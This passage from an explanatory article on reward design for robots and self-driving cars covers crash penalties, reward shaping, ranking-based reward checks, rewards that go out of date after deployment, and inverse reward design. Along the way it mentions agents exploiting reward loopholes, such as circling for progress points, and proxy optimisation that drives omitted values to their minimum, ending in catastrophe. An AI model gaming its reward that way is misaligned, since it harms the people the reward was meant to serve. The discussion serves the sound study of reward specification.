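The parked car scores 0 and a completed drive scores 1,003. One metre of progress is worth as much as 50,000 wrecked cars.

Training on this reward still discourages crashing, because a crash forfeits the points for the rest of the route. The problem arises when the car can't finish safely, because refusing to drive then scores lowest. Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths, and they left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. They expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same ordering, and a gap of 501 to 0 leaves a lot of room for error in those assumptions.

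### The crash rate at which driving stops paying

The two remaining rewards put the crash last, as they should, but that doesn't show that the penalty is large enough. People sometimes decide not to drive in a snowstorm because the risk is too high. To find where a reward draws that line, let $p$ be the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

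where $G$ is the total reward for each outcome. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −20. Then $0 = 10p - 20(1-p)$, which gives $p = 2/3$, or two successful trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 10 + 10 + 5 = 25 km per crash. A policy that crashes any less often than that scores better by driving than by staying parked. For a trip of length $L$, the general formula is

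$$\text{km per crash} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right) L$$

Now suppose people would accept one crash per million kilometres. That is 100,000 trip lengths, so there must be 99,999.5 successful trips for each crash. Each success earns 10 points, so the crash must score −999,995 to cancel them all, rather than the −20 the designer wrote. Few people would arrive at a penalty that large by judging how bad a crash feels compared with a good trip.

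For the two driving rewards, the break-even rates were one crash per 1.02 km and one per 0.11 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated that a drunk teenager crashes about once in 2,000 km, by taking the rate of police-reported crashes among US drivers aged 16 to 17 and multiplying it by 37 to represent drunk driving. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that for driving to outscore staying parked. The two tasks were only 40 metres and about 20 metres long, which lowers their break-even distances per crash. But if the same scores applied to 10 km trips, the rates would still be only one crash per 256 km and one per 56 km.

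Knox and colleagues recommend softening the penalty early in training, but the designer still has to choose its final size. They suggest setting that size by expressing every term of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for small risks of death. In 2020 it valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, but a hospital has no such figure for a nurse's discomfort when a robot brushes past.

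### Loopholes and warning signs

Looking for loopholes requires a trained policy. A common loophole lets a car collect progress points repeatedly by driving in circles. When a policy does something odd, the designer can take a recorded trip, edit out the odd part while changing as little else as possible, and compare the total reward of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no glaring loopholes in the driving papers, and think that trial and error had probably removed them.

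All eight teams that described their design process had tuned their rewards by trial and error, and only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions. A reward can also count the same harm twice, which is easy to miss. For example, a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both cover damage to the car, but removing the first would leave injuries uncounted, and removing the second would leave out wear.

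### Driving rewards since the audit

Later reviews have catalogued driving rewards without repeating the risk calculation. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most papers still added their reward terms together, that nine left out comfort and that none adjusted the reward to the driving context. Many used the same penalty for every collision, whether the car scraped something at low speed or hit a pedestrian at high speed. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a car could collect indefinitely by staying parked.

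Recent rewards don't look much stricter. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) trains a car in CARLA with a reward of 200 points for reaching the goal and −500 for a collision. If those were the only terms and a parked car scored 0, driving would break even with parking at one crash per three route lengths. The full reward has many other terms, including a penalty for driving below the target speed. A parked car would receive that penalty at every step, which makes risky driving score better relative to parking.

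Simplifying a reward can remove the shaping without fixing the risk problem. *CaRL* (2025) argues that complicated driving rewards keep the learner stuck in mediocre behaviour, and makes route completion the only source of reward. Collisions end the trip, and lesser offences such as speeding reduce the reward. With larger training batches, this reward produced better driving than a popular complex one. As described, though, it gives a car that crashes halfway half the route's reward and a parked car nothing, so it would fail the same comparison as CARLA's reward.

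Abouelazm and colleagues found no systematic way to validate rewards other than Knox and colleagues' checks, and they consider those impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. Software can do part of the checking. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes the reward and the vehicle as a formal model, which a program searches for violations of rules the designer has to come up with, such as a rule that progress must never make up for lost safety. When the program finds a violation, it shows the designer an example before training starts.

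### Adding hints safely

A designer who wants to keep some shaping can use a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the meal robot's engineer adds a point for every metre the robot moves towards the ward. If the robot loses no points for moving away, it can go back and forth over the same ten metres and gain ten points a lap. If the engineer also subtracts a point for every metre it moves away, each lap adds zero. Because the corridor and the detour end at the same ward, the shaping adds the same amount to both, and the corridor still scores three points more than the detour.

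Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this idea, now known as *potential-based shaping*. The designer picks a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that says roughly how promising it is, and adds the following reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The robot gains the potential of each state when it enters and gives it back when it leaves. Over a trip of $N$ steps, everything in between cancels:

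$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The robot can't influence where it starts, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever it does. If the trip goes on forever, the discount shrinks the other term to zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

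Because real trips end, the leftover $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can favour one ending over another. The usual fix, which *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, is to set the potential to zero in every state that ends a trip. Without discounting, CARLA's reward of a point per metre of progress is already a difference in potential, with $\Phi$ equal to the metres covered. The crashed car scores higher than the parked car because it keeps its 500 points when the trip ends. Under the zero rule it would lose them, and if the speed term worked the same way, it would finish 2 points behind the parked car. A completed drive would also lose its 1,000 points, leaving no reward for arriving. The designer would then have to decide how much to reward arriving, which the original reward didn't specify.

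Some researchers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps the potential at the end of an episode to speed up learning, and relies on the rest of its procedure to recover the best policy. The rewards that a language model wrote for *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) never had the guarantee, because they omitted the discount correction and sometimes included penalties for lack of progress, which don't fit the formula. Bonuses given at every step are a particular problem because they can make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

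Converting an arbitrary hint into potential form is also harder than it looks. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers published a general method for doing so in 2015, but others showed in 2022 that it could change the best policy. Where the guarantee does hold, it applies to the reward the designer wrote, even if that reward is wrong. If the meal robot's penalty for close passes should be −3 and the engineer wrote −2, safe shaping will preserve the error.

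### Comparing two rankings

The crash-or-park comparison uses a single pair of trips. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extended it to a whole list. A person ranks a set of behaviours, the reward's totals give a second ranking, and the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well the two agree. It is the version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

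$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it, as long as the trips within each comparison start from the same distribution of situations.

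In their example, a successful drive scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash scores 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The reward and most people agree on the other five of the six pairs of outcomes, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 for the reward to rank the gamble below staying parked.

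The coefficient counts every disagreement equally, however serious it is. Here the only disagreement is about whether a car with a one-in-ten chance of crashing should set off at all. If the list had left out that risky drive, the same reward would have scored a perfect 1. The score therefore depends heavily on which behaviours the person ranks, and Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied set. In Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld from the trial-and-error study, scores based on 12 trips closely tracked scores based on 1,200. But that reward has only four numbers, and a hospital robot can go wrong in many more ways.

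In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. All could see an expert's ranking of 12 trips. With only the rewards and this ranking, they picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. With the coefficient they were right 93% of the time, and with a chart as well, 95%. They also found the work easier. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, so it had none of the mistakes and inconsistencies of a person's ranking. The comparison of working times also left out the time an expert would need to produce a ranking.

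*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had judged pairs of landings, and all the participants could see 15 of those judgements and the total reward their current weights gave each landing. Six participants could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for agents trained on the other five participants' rewards.

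The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The spread of the second group's results almost certainly means that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. It is still striking that a single summary number helped people who could already see every comparison it summarised. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so it didn't save them much work.

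The team then had a program search for weights that maximise a smooth version of the coefficient, and it did about as well as the people who had used the coefficient. Once a program optimises the coefficient, a high value is no longer independent evidence that the reward is right. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies automatically, finds that robotics researchers have barely studied how far a policy can be trained against a learned judge before the scores become meaningless. It proposes having a separate panel of judges, kept out of training, review the behaviour that passed, and reporting how much of it the panel rejects.

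### Letting the robot choose the test

A designer who picks the test cases will tend to pick situations that have already come to mind. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot suggest them. It treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one (an idea from inverse reward design) and keeps a range of candidate weights that would explain what the designer wrote. It then looks for an environment $M$ where the designer's next answer should narrow that range the most:

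$$f(M) = H(w \mid \text{answers so far}) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(w \mid \text{answers so far and the answer for } M)\big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the robot is about the weights $w$. The designer watches the behavior that the current reward produces in the proposed environment and revises the reward, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the meal robot's candidate weights for close passes are −2 and −3. If the detour takes 50 seconds, both weights favour the same route, so the engineer's reaction would not help the robot choose between them. The weights favour different routes in the original building, where the detour takes 55 seconds. The robot should therefore propose that building, and the engineer then sees it brush past people in the corridor.

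He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones, with a reward made of six features. Fourteen robotics experts from their own institution took part over video calls. The experts spent ten minutes getting to know the features, then designed rewards over four rounds with each of three ways of choosing the next environment: the robot's proposals, the most crowded roads and random picks. He and Dragan then counted violations of seven rules, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping, in environments the experts hadn't seen. The robot's proposals led to the fewest violations on average.

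The crowded roads were less useful than they sound, because they tended to resemble one another and earlier revisions had often already dealt with them. Some of the revealing cases looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash. Searching for environments where the car breaks the rules would be simpler, but He and Dragan object that rules miss many failures. Tailgating broke none of the seven rules, and neither did several near misses that the experts rated as serious failures.

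The study was small, the other cars drove at constant speed, and the experts worked with features someone else had chosen. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the robot must plan a drive for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. This would be infeasible with a policy that takes days to train. Most importantly, the robot can only propose environments its simulator can produce. He and Dragan warn that if the real world differs drastically from those, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

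### Whether the reward will stay right

He and Dragan assume that one set of true weights holds during development and after deployment. The other methods implicitly make a similar assumption, since they compare the reward with what somebody wants at the time of the check. Knox and colleagues point out that some weights have to change, such as the weight on fuel when its price rises or falls. They also expect the people with a stake in a car, and how much each person counts, to vary by region.

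The meal robot's reward could match the nurses' ranking perfectly in March and be wrong in June, when the ward for patients recovering from falls opens. If the engineer saved the ranked trips, she could rerun the comparison in minutes, but the result would be the same because neither the reward nor the saved ranking has changed. The engineer would discover the problem only if someone realised that people now want something different and asked them to rank the trips again.

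## What goes wrong when the intended reward changes after deployment

A robot in another hypothetical hospital delivers supplies to a ward. It loses 1 point for every minute of travel and $w$ points for every close pass, which means coming within a metre of somebody. Route A takes 4 minutes and has 3 close passes. Route B takes 7 minutes and has none, so

$$R_w(A) = -4 - 3w, \qquad R_w(B) = -7$$

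When the engineer trained the robot, the staff considered a close pass about as bad as half a minute's delay, so she set $w$ to 0.5. Route A scored −5.5 and route B scored −7, and the robot learned to take A. The hospital later tightened its infection-control rules, and the staff became willing to accept two minutes' delay to avoid one close pass. With $w$ at 2, A scores −10 and B still scores −7. The routes tie at −7 when $w = 1$, and B is better for any larger $w$.

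The frozen policy keeps choosing A, so every trip is 3 points worse than it needs to be. The robot's log still shows −5.5 per trip because the logging software also uses the old weight.

The log is wrong by 4.5 points per trip, but the hospital loses only 3, because even the best available route has a penalty of 7 points. If $w$ were below 1, the outdated weight would be harmless, like a small error in the meal robot's reward. Above 1, the hospital loses $3(w-1)$ points per trip.

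### How a reward goes out of date

In the infection-control case, the same people want a different trade-off. A change in the surroundings can do similar damage even when people's wishes stay the same, because the formula no longer captures them. Suppose the robot's software counts a close pass only when it detects someone standing, which worked well while everybody in the corridor was on their feet. The hospital then runs short of beds and puts six patients on trolleys along route A. The staff still think avoiding a close pass is worth half a minute, but A now has nine close passes and should score −8.5. The robot counts only three and logs −5.5.

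Rewards a robot learns from people can fail in the same way. In an example from *GIFT*, someone shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person wanted it to keep liquids away from anything water would damage. Both rewards lead to the same behavior until somebody puts a different device on the table.

The hospital may also send the robot to people the engineer never consulted. Suppose it starts serving a second ward, with routes of the same lengths, where the patients have weak immune systems and the staff put $w$ at 2. No single weight suits both wards, because the second ward loses 3 points a trip if the robot always takes A, and the first loses 1.5 if it always takes B.

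People may also find out what they want by watching the robot. The staff suggested 0.5 before any of them had worked alongside it. After a month of stepping around it during medicine rounds, they might say 2. It is hard to tell whether their wishes changed or they only now discovered them, but the engineer has to make the same repair either way. (The robot may also have changed what they want, a possibility that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.)

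A hardware fault can also make the robot choose the worse route, even when the reward is still right. Suppose a worn motor slows the robot on a ramp, so that route A takes 6 minutes. At the original weight, A then scores −7.5, while B, which has no ramp, scores −7. The frozen policy still takes A. In this case, the engineer can retrain it on the same reward, with the slower motor included in the simulator.

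| What changes | Frozen policy | Planner | Logged reward on A | How the fault comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings: patients on trolleys that the software doesn't count | Keeps to A | Keeps to A, although its weight is right | −5.5 | Complaints about one corridor, starting when the trolleys arrive |
| Trade-off: new infection-control rules | Keeps to A | Keeps to A until someone enters the new weight | −5.5 | Overrides and complaints, starting when the rules change |
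| Site: a second ward with frailer patients | Keeps to A for both wards | Takes B for the second ward once someone enters that ward's weight | −5.5 | Complaints from one ward only |
| Experience: staff learn what they want | Keeps to A | Keeps to A until someone enters the new weight | −5.5 | Complaints that build up with no event to explain them |
| Hardware: a worn motor | Keeps to A | Takes B once its travel times are up to date | −7.5 | The log |

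The trolley case goes wrong because patients on trolleys aren't counted, so the better repair is to count them. The planner responds quickly to a new weight, and an engineer could make it choose B by raising $w$ above 1, but the robot would then take needless detours around people standing elsewhere in the building.

Researchers don't always separate these cases. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways for robots to keep improving after deployment. It distinguishes changes in the robot from changes in the world, but counts both new objects and shifting user needs as changes in the world. Its proposed long-term objective adds up the usefulness of the robot's work and subtracts penalties for changing too quickly and for losing old skills. The paper takes the measure of usefulness as given, so a robot could do well on this objective while getting better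 at something people no longer want.

### High scores and rising complaints

Only the worn motor lowers the logged reward, so an engineer who monitors that reward will notice the wear within days but may never notice the other problems.

Overrides lower the logged reward only slightly. Suppose nurses stopped the robot on one trip in 50 before the infection-control change and stop it on one trip in five afterwards, for a minute each time. The override rate has risen tenfold, but the average logged reward has fallen from −5.52 to −5.70, a drop of about 3% that a slightly busier corridor could also cause.

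The logged reward can even improve. If the staff learn to duck into doorways when the robot approaches, close passes on A might fall from three to one, and the logged reward would rise from −5.5 to −4.5. The robot would seem more considerate, but the nurses would be doing more work. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies of hospital robots, describes a similar burden on pharmacy staff, who were frustrated at constantly rearranging their routines around the robots' limitations. People who have adapted to a robot may also stop complaining about it, so a drop in complaints is weak evidence that the reward is right.

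Robotics teams mostly log whether the machine works. *Sobi* (2021) covers a 16-day run of a service robot on a university campus. The robot was in motion for 65.4 hours and covered 66.6 km, and most errors came from its own software. Those figures help in judging reliability, but they would be the same if everyone on campus had wanted the robot to keep further away. In a separate study, the team did ask 12 people about the robot's services, and they found the services useful. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) advises teams to record missed dockings, network failures and recovery times from the start. It also recommends using long deployments to measure how many alerts staff have to deal with and how the robot affects their workload, which is closer to what the delivery robot's engineer needs.

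The timing of a satisfaction survey also matters. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) warns that people engage differently with a robot once the novelty wears off. A survey in the first week would partly measure the effect of that novelty.

Even with a careful record of overrides, a robot needs time to tell an exception from a lasting change. *AdaHome* (2026) presents a smart-home assistant and tests it on both. In a *temporary deviation*, a user makes the same choice twice, picks something else once and then goes back. In a *preference shift*, the user stays with the new choice. The two sequences are identical for the first three choices. In the hospital, a nurse who stops the robot once may just have had a spill to clean up. A robot that adapts immediately will sometimes mistake an exception like this for a new rule, but a robot that waits will keep doing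 the wrong thing for longer if the preference has changed.

One event can also change several weights together. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well digital assistants track a user's changing preferences, assumes that a life event that affects someone's preferences changes two to five related ones. Its team surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to compare that assumption with real behaviour. New infection-control rules might likewise change how much the staff mind a robot waiting in a doorway or sharing a lift, and an engineer who corrects only $w$ would miss those changes.

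### Why leaving things out gets worse over time

A fixed reward can become outdated even if people's underlying values stay the same, because the robot's own work changes the situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyze this in a general model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U$ rises with each one. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. The person gives the robot a proxy that covers only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy towards its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about the algorithm the robot uses to do this.

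They illustrate it with four attributes that add up to the utility and whose squares can total at most 100:

$$U = s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4, \qquad s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + s_4^2 \le 100$$

In hospital terms, let the attributes be fast deliveries, full loads, quiet corridors and uninterrupted nursing. The proxy includes only the first two. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the robot shifts resources evenly:

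| Stage | Fast deliveries | Full loads | Quiet corridors | Uninterrupted nursing | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility also rises at first, because there are few fast deliveries and adding more uses little of the budget of 100 units. Going from 1 to 2 uses 3 units, while going from 7 to 8 uses 15. A hospital that judged the robot at the midpoint would have been right to be pleased with it. After that, utility falls because each gain in speed is worth less than the quiet lost.

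Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. The resulting harm can be small. The hospital, for example, ends up only a little worse off than it started, because quiet can't fall below zero. Their main theorem identifies when the harm has no limit. It requires that for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, utility eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some incomplete proxy.

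The theorem doesn't apply directly to the delivery robot. Its reward includes close passes, though with an outdated weight, and because it can only choose between two routes, it can't trade away anything indefinitely. It can lose at most 3 points a trip. The theorem matters more for robots with many ways to pursue a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a humanoid running an untrained network will probably just fall over, but a superintelligent one maximising a random reward could rearrange the world. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed reward on outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. They propose limiting the agent's capabilities, and show that the right limit both prevents catastrophe and produces valuable results.

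Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider changing the reward instead. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world, picks the $J$ attributes where a unit of resources would do most good, and writes a new proxy that includes only those. In the hospital example, that would mean rewarding speed and full loads at the start and stopping at the midpoint, where all four attributes are equally worth improving and utility is at its maximum. The proof that every step helps needs several things to be true:

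- The robot has to be *efficient*, which rules out sacrificing quiet without getting a corresponding gain in speed. A robot that wastes resources could do any amount of harm before the next update, and the only safe instruction would be to switch it off immediately.
- The robot has to change the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy, because the guarantee holds only near the state in which they wrote it.
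- The person has to see the whole state, know what they value most in it and still be able to change the proxy or stop the robot.

These conditions are hard for a hospital to meet. Nobody measures interruptions to nursing every day, and the staff affected by them usually can't edit the reward.

The model also keeps $U$ fixed. Updates let the person respond to a changed world, but the theorem doesn't address how often to check whether the person's wishes have changed. Suppose the hospital reviews the delivery robot's reward every 90 days and the infection-control rules change the day after a review. At 40 trips a day, the loss comes to 10,800 points before the next review, or 180 hours of waiting at one point per minute of delay. Reviewing the reward whenever the rules change would avoid most of this loss, but it wouldn't catch cases where staff gradually discover that they mind the robot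 more than they expected.

### Shifts in robots at work

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, for example, deliberately changed how its cars trade off deference against assertiveness. The cars used to be extremely deferential. According to the reporter Katherine Bindley in KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), they always let another driver go first when both reached a four-way stop together. The company then made them "confidently assertive". In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a Waymo director said that passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company needed the change to expand in San Francisco.

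One pedestrian was startled when a Waymo car accelerated as soon as he had cleared its front, and police pulled over another Waymo car for an illegal U-turn. Yet Waymo's safety figures remained strong. Bindley cites the company's figure of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars have prevented injuries to at least 841 people over 270 million miles. These figures are compatible with the complaints because injury counts don't measure how it feels to cross in front of a car. It is unclear from Waymo's accounts whether it changed a reward or some other part of the software.

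The best-known hospital example is Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi's study of one hospital's delivery robot in the 2000s. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review, reports that staff on an acute medical ward hardly tolerated the robot and found its interruptions disturbing, while a maternity unit had a different experience. Boinot (2010), in *A robot as a co-worker?*, explains that staff on the medical ward constantly dealt with emergencies, and nobody might be free to load the robot when it arrived on schedule. On the maternity unit, someone was always there to load it, and the team came to see it as a useful colleague. Arriving on schedule was therefore much more useful on the maternity unit than on the medical ward.

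A change can also look like a success to the people who measure it. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, another review, describes a hospital where a TUG delivery robot cut the pharmacy's average time from receiving an order to sending it out by 29.6% and saved an estimated $14,100 a year. Nurses found the robot reliable but were unhappy that they now had to sort and store the medicines, which technicians had done before. A reward based on delivery times would not include that extra work.

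The evidence that people learn what they want from a robot by using it is mostly indirect. Nurses interviewed for *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* hoped that robots would fetch water and other simple items. The nurses in *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, who had tried a robot, found it cumbersome to collect an item, load it and start the delivery from a dashboard. They said that carrying things to the patient themselves was more straightforward. These were different nurses discussing different robots, so the comparison doesn't show that anybody changed their mind, but it suggests that an engineer who sets the reward weights from interviews before deployment should expect to revise them.

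Driverless cars in San Francisco show how unusual surroundings can expose a problem that may be largely missing from public records. Stopping is often sensible when a car is unsure what to do, but not in front of a fire engine. In a presentation titled *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, city officials Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) counted about 50 fire department reports of interference in 2023 and almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless service began. They thought the true total was much higher. The two operators, Cruise and Waymo, didn't disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly, and California's regulators collected no data on the frequency or effects of these incidents. Mission Local (2023) found that the fire department made the most reports, four, on a day when windstorms brought down a record number of trees. The cars' rewards may have had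 nothing to do with these incidents, since poor detection of hoses and caution tape could produce the same reports.

There is little field evidence for reward shift. None of these accounts includes the robot's reward function or tracks its logged reward alongside complaints over time, so nobody can check whether the pattern in the hospital example occurred. Even basic evaluations are scarce. *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare*, an editorial, reports no peer-reviewed evidence that two robots common in American hospitals, TUG and Moxi, are useful. That seems too strong for TUG, given the pharmacy results, though those come from only one pharmacy. Nguyen and colleagues found no standard test for robots whose conditions keep changing. It is reasonable to expect reward shifts in any long deployment, but there is no good estimate of how common they are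 or how much harm they do.

### The cost of changing a robot that is already at work

Once someone notices the problem, retraining may be the easy part of fixing it, since learning to choose between two corridors should take less computation than learning to walk. The hospital also has to confirm that the new policy is safe and does what the staff now want.

*Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) outlines how such a check could work. Human auditors watch the robot in segments and mark each one as acceptable or not. During training, they respond to an unacceptable segment by switching to a different reward from a prepared collection. After training, they review the finished policy and publish the share of acceptable segments for each task, so that users know where to trust it. This is a proposal, without experiments. Bharadhwaj admits that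 people can't watch a robot for hours or days, that changing rewards make training harder, and that somebody has to think of good alternatives in advance. The published shares also go out of date when the intended reward changes. Auditors who approved the delivery robot's trips along A under the old infection-control rules would have to watch again under the new ones.

Public figures for the cost of revalidation are scarce, but Waymo's trouble with school buses gives some idea of how long it can take. Some of its cars slowed or stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. Waymo said it had finished updating the software on every affected car in November 2025. A year later, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because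 most of the incidents had happened after it. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March. Waymo knew exactly what it wanted the cars to do, because the law on passing school buses hadn't changed, whereas a hospital whose staff have only begun to complain would first have to work out what it wanted.

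## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants

When the hospital's engineer set the weight on close passes to 0.5, she had one building and one group of staff in mind. Both the frozen policy and the planner treat that number as the definition of what the hospital wants, but Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating it as evidence. The engineer chose 0.5 because it led to good trips where she tried it, so the number is informative about what the hospital wants in that building, but much less so about situations she never considered.

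In the running example from "Inverse Reward Design", a designer called Alice wants a robot to cross dirt and grass to reach a target. She rewards reaching the target quickly and penalises grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward has no penalty for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through any lava in its path. *Inverse reward design* means inferring the intended reward from the written one and the setting it was written for.

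### From the written weights back to the intended ones

The method rests on one assumption about designers. The better the behaviour that a reward produces in the training environment, judged by the intended reward, the more likely the designer is to write that reward. Let $w^*$ be the intended weights, $\tilde w$ the written ones and $\tilde M$ the environment the designer had in mind. A robot that optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ produces certain average feature totals $\tilde\phi$, such as minutes of travel and number of close passes. Then

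$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

The number $\beta$ represents the designer's skill. At zero she picks rewards at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability that some candidate $w$ is the intended reward:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top}\phi(w')\right)dw'$$

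$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the written reward. $Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward $w'$ the designer could have written, where $\phi(w')$ is the vector of feature totals that $w'$ would produce.

Suppose the staff's weight on close passes is either 0.5 or 2, the engineer can write either number, and $\beta$ is 1. In the original building, writing 0.5 sends the robot along route A and writing 2 sends it along route B. If the staff want 0.5, A scores −5.5 and B scores −7, so the engineer writes 0.5 with probability $e^{-5.5}/(e^{-5.5}+e^{-7})$, or about 82%. If they want 2, A scores −10, and she writes 0.5 about 5% of the time. Seeing her write 0.5 therefore favours an intended weight of 0.5 over 2 by about 17 to 1.

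Now suppose she had tested the robot only in a wing where both routes had three close passes. The robot takes the quicker route whichever weight she writes, so her choice should be no evidence of which weight she wants. The numerator alone would wrongly favor 0.5, because a lighter penalty makes every trip score better, and the numerator is 90 times larger for 0.5 than for 2. $Z(w)$ is also 90 times larger, so the ratio is the same for both weights.

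$Z$ has two terms when there are two possible rewards, but with realistic weights it is an integral over an enormous space. Evaluating the integrand at a single point requires solving a planning problem to find how a robot with that reward would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of rewards. The other treats the trips that $\tilde w$ produces as if the designer had demonstrated them, with $\beta$ as the number of demonstrations, and then applies a standard method for learning rewards from demonstrations.

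### Planning when several rewards fit

If Alice's training map had no lava, then lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 all lead to the same trips on it. They explain what she wrote equally well, and the 0 in her reward gets no special credit. Say that on a new map the robot can take a shortcut of four squares, one of them lava, or go round in six squares, and that each square costs a point:

| Lava weight | Shortcut | Way round |
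|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −6 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| +10 | +6 | −6 |
| Average of the three | −4 | −6 |
| Worst of the three | −14 | −6 |

A robot that plans on the average crosses the lava, just as the literal robot does. Because the total reward is a weighted sum, maximising its expected value is the same as planning with the average weights, and all the uncertainty drops out. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round. It looks for the trip $\xi$ whose lowest score, over a sample $W$ of plausible weights, is as high as possible:

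$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in W}\ w^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

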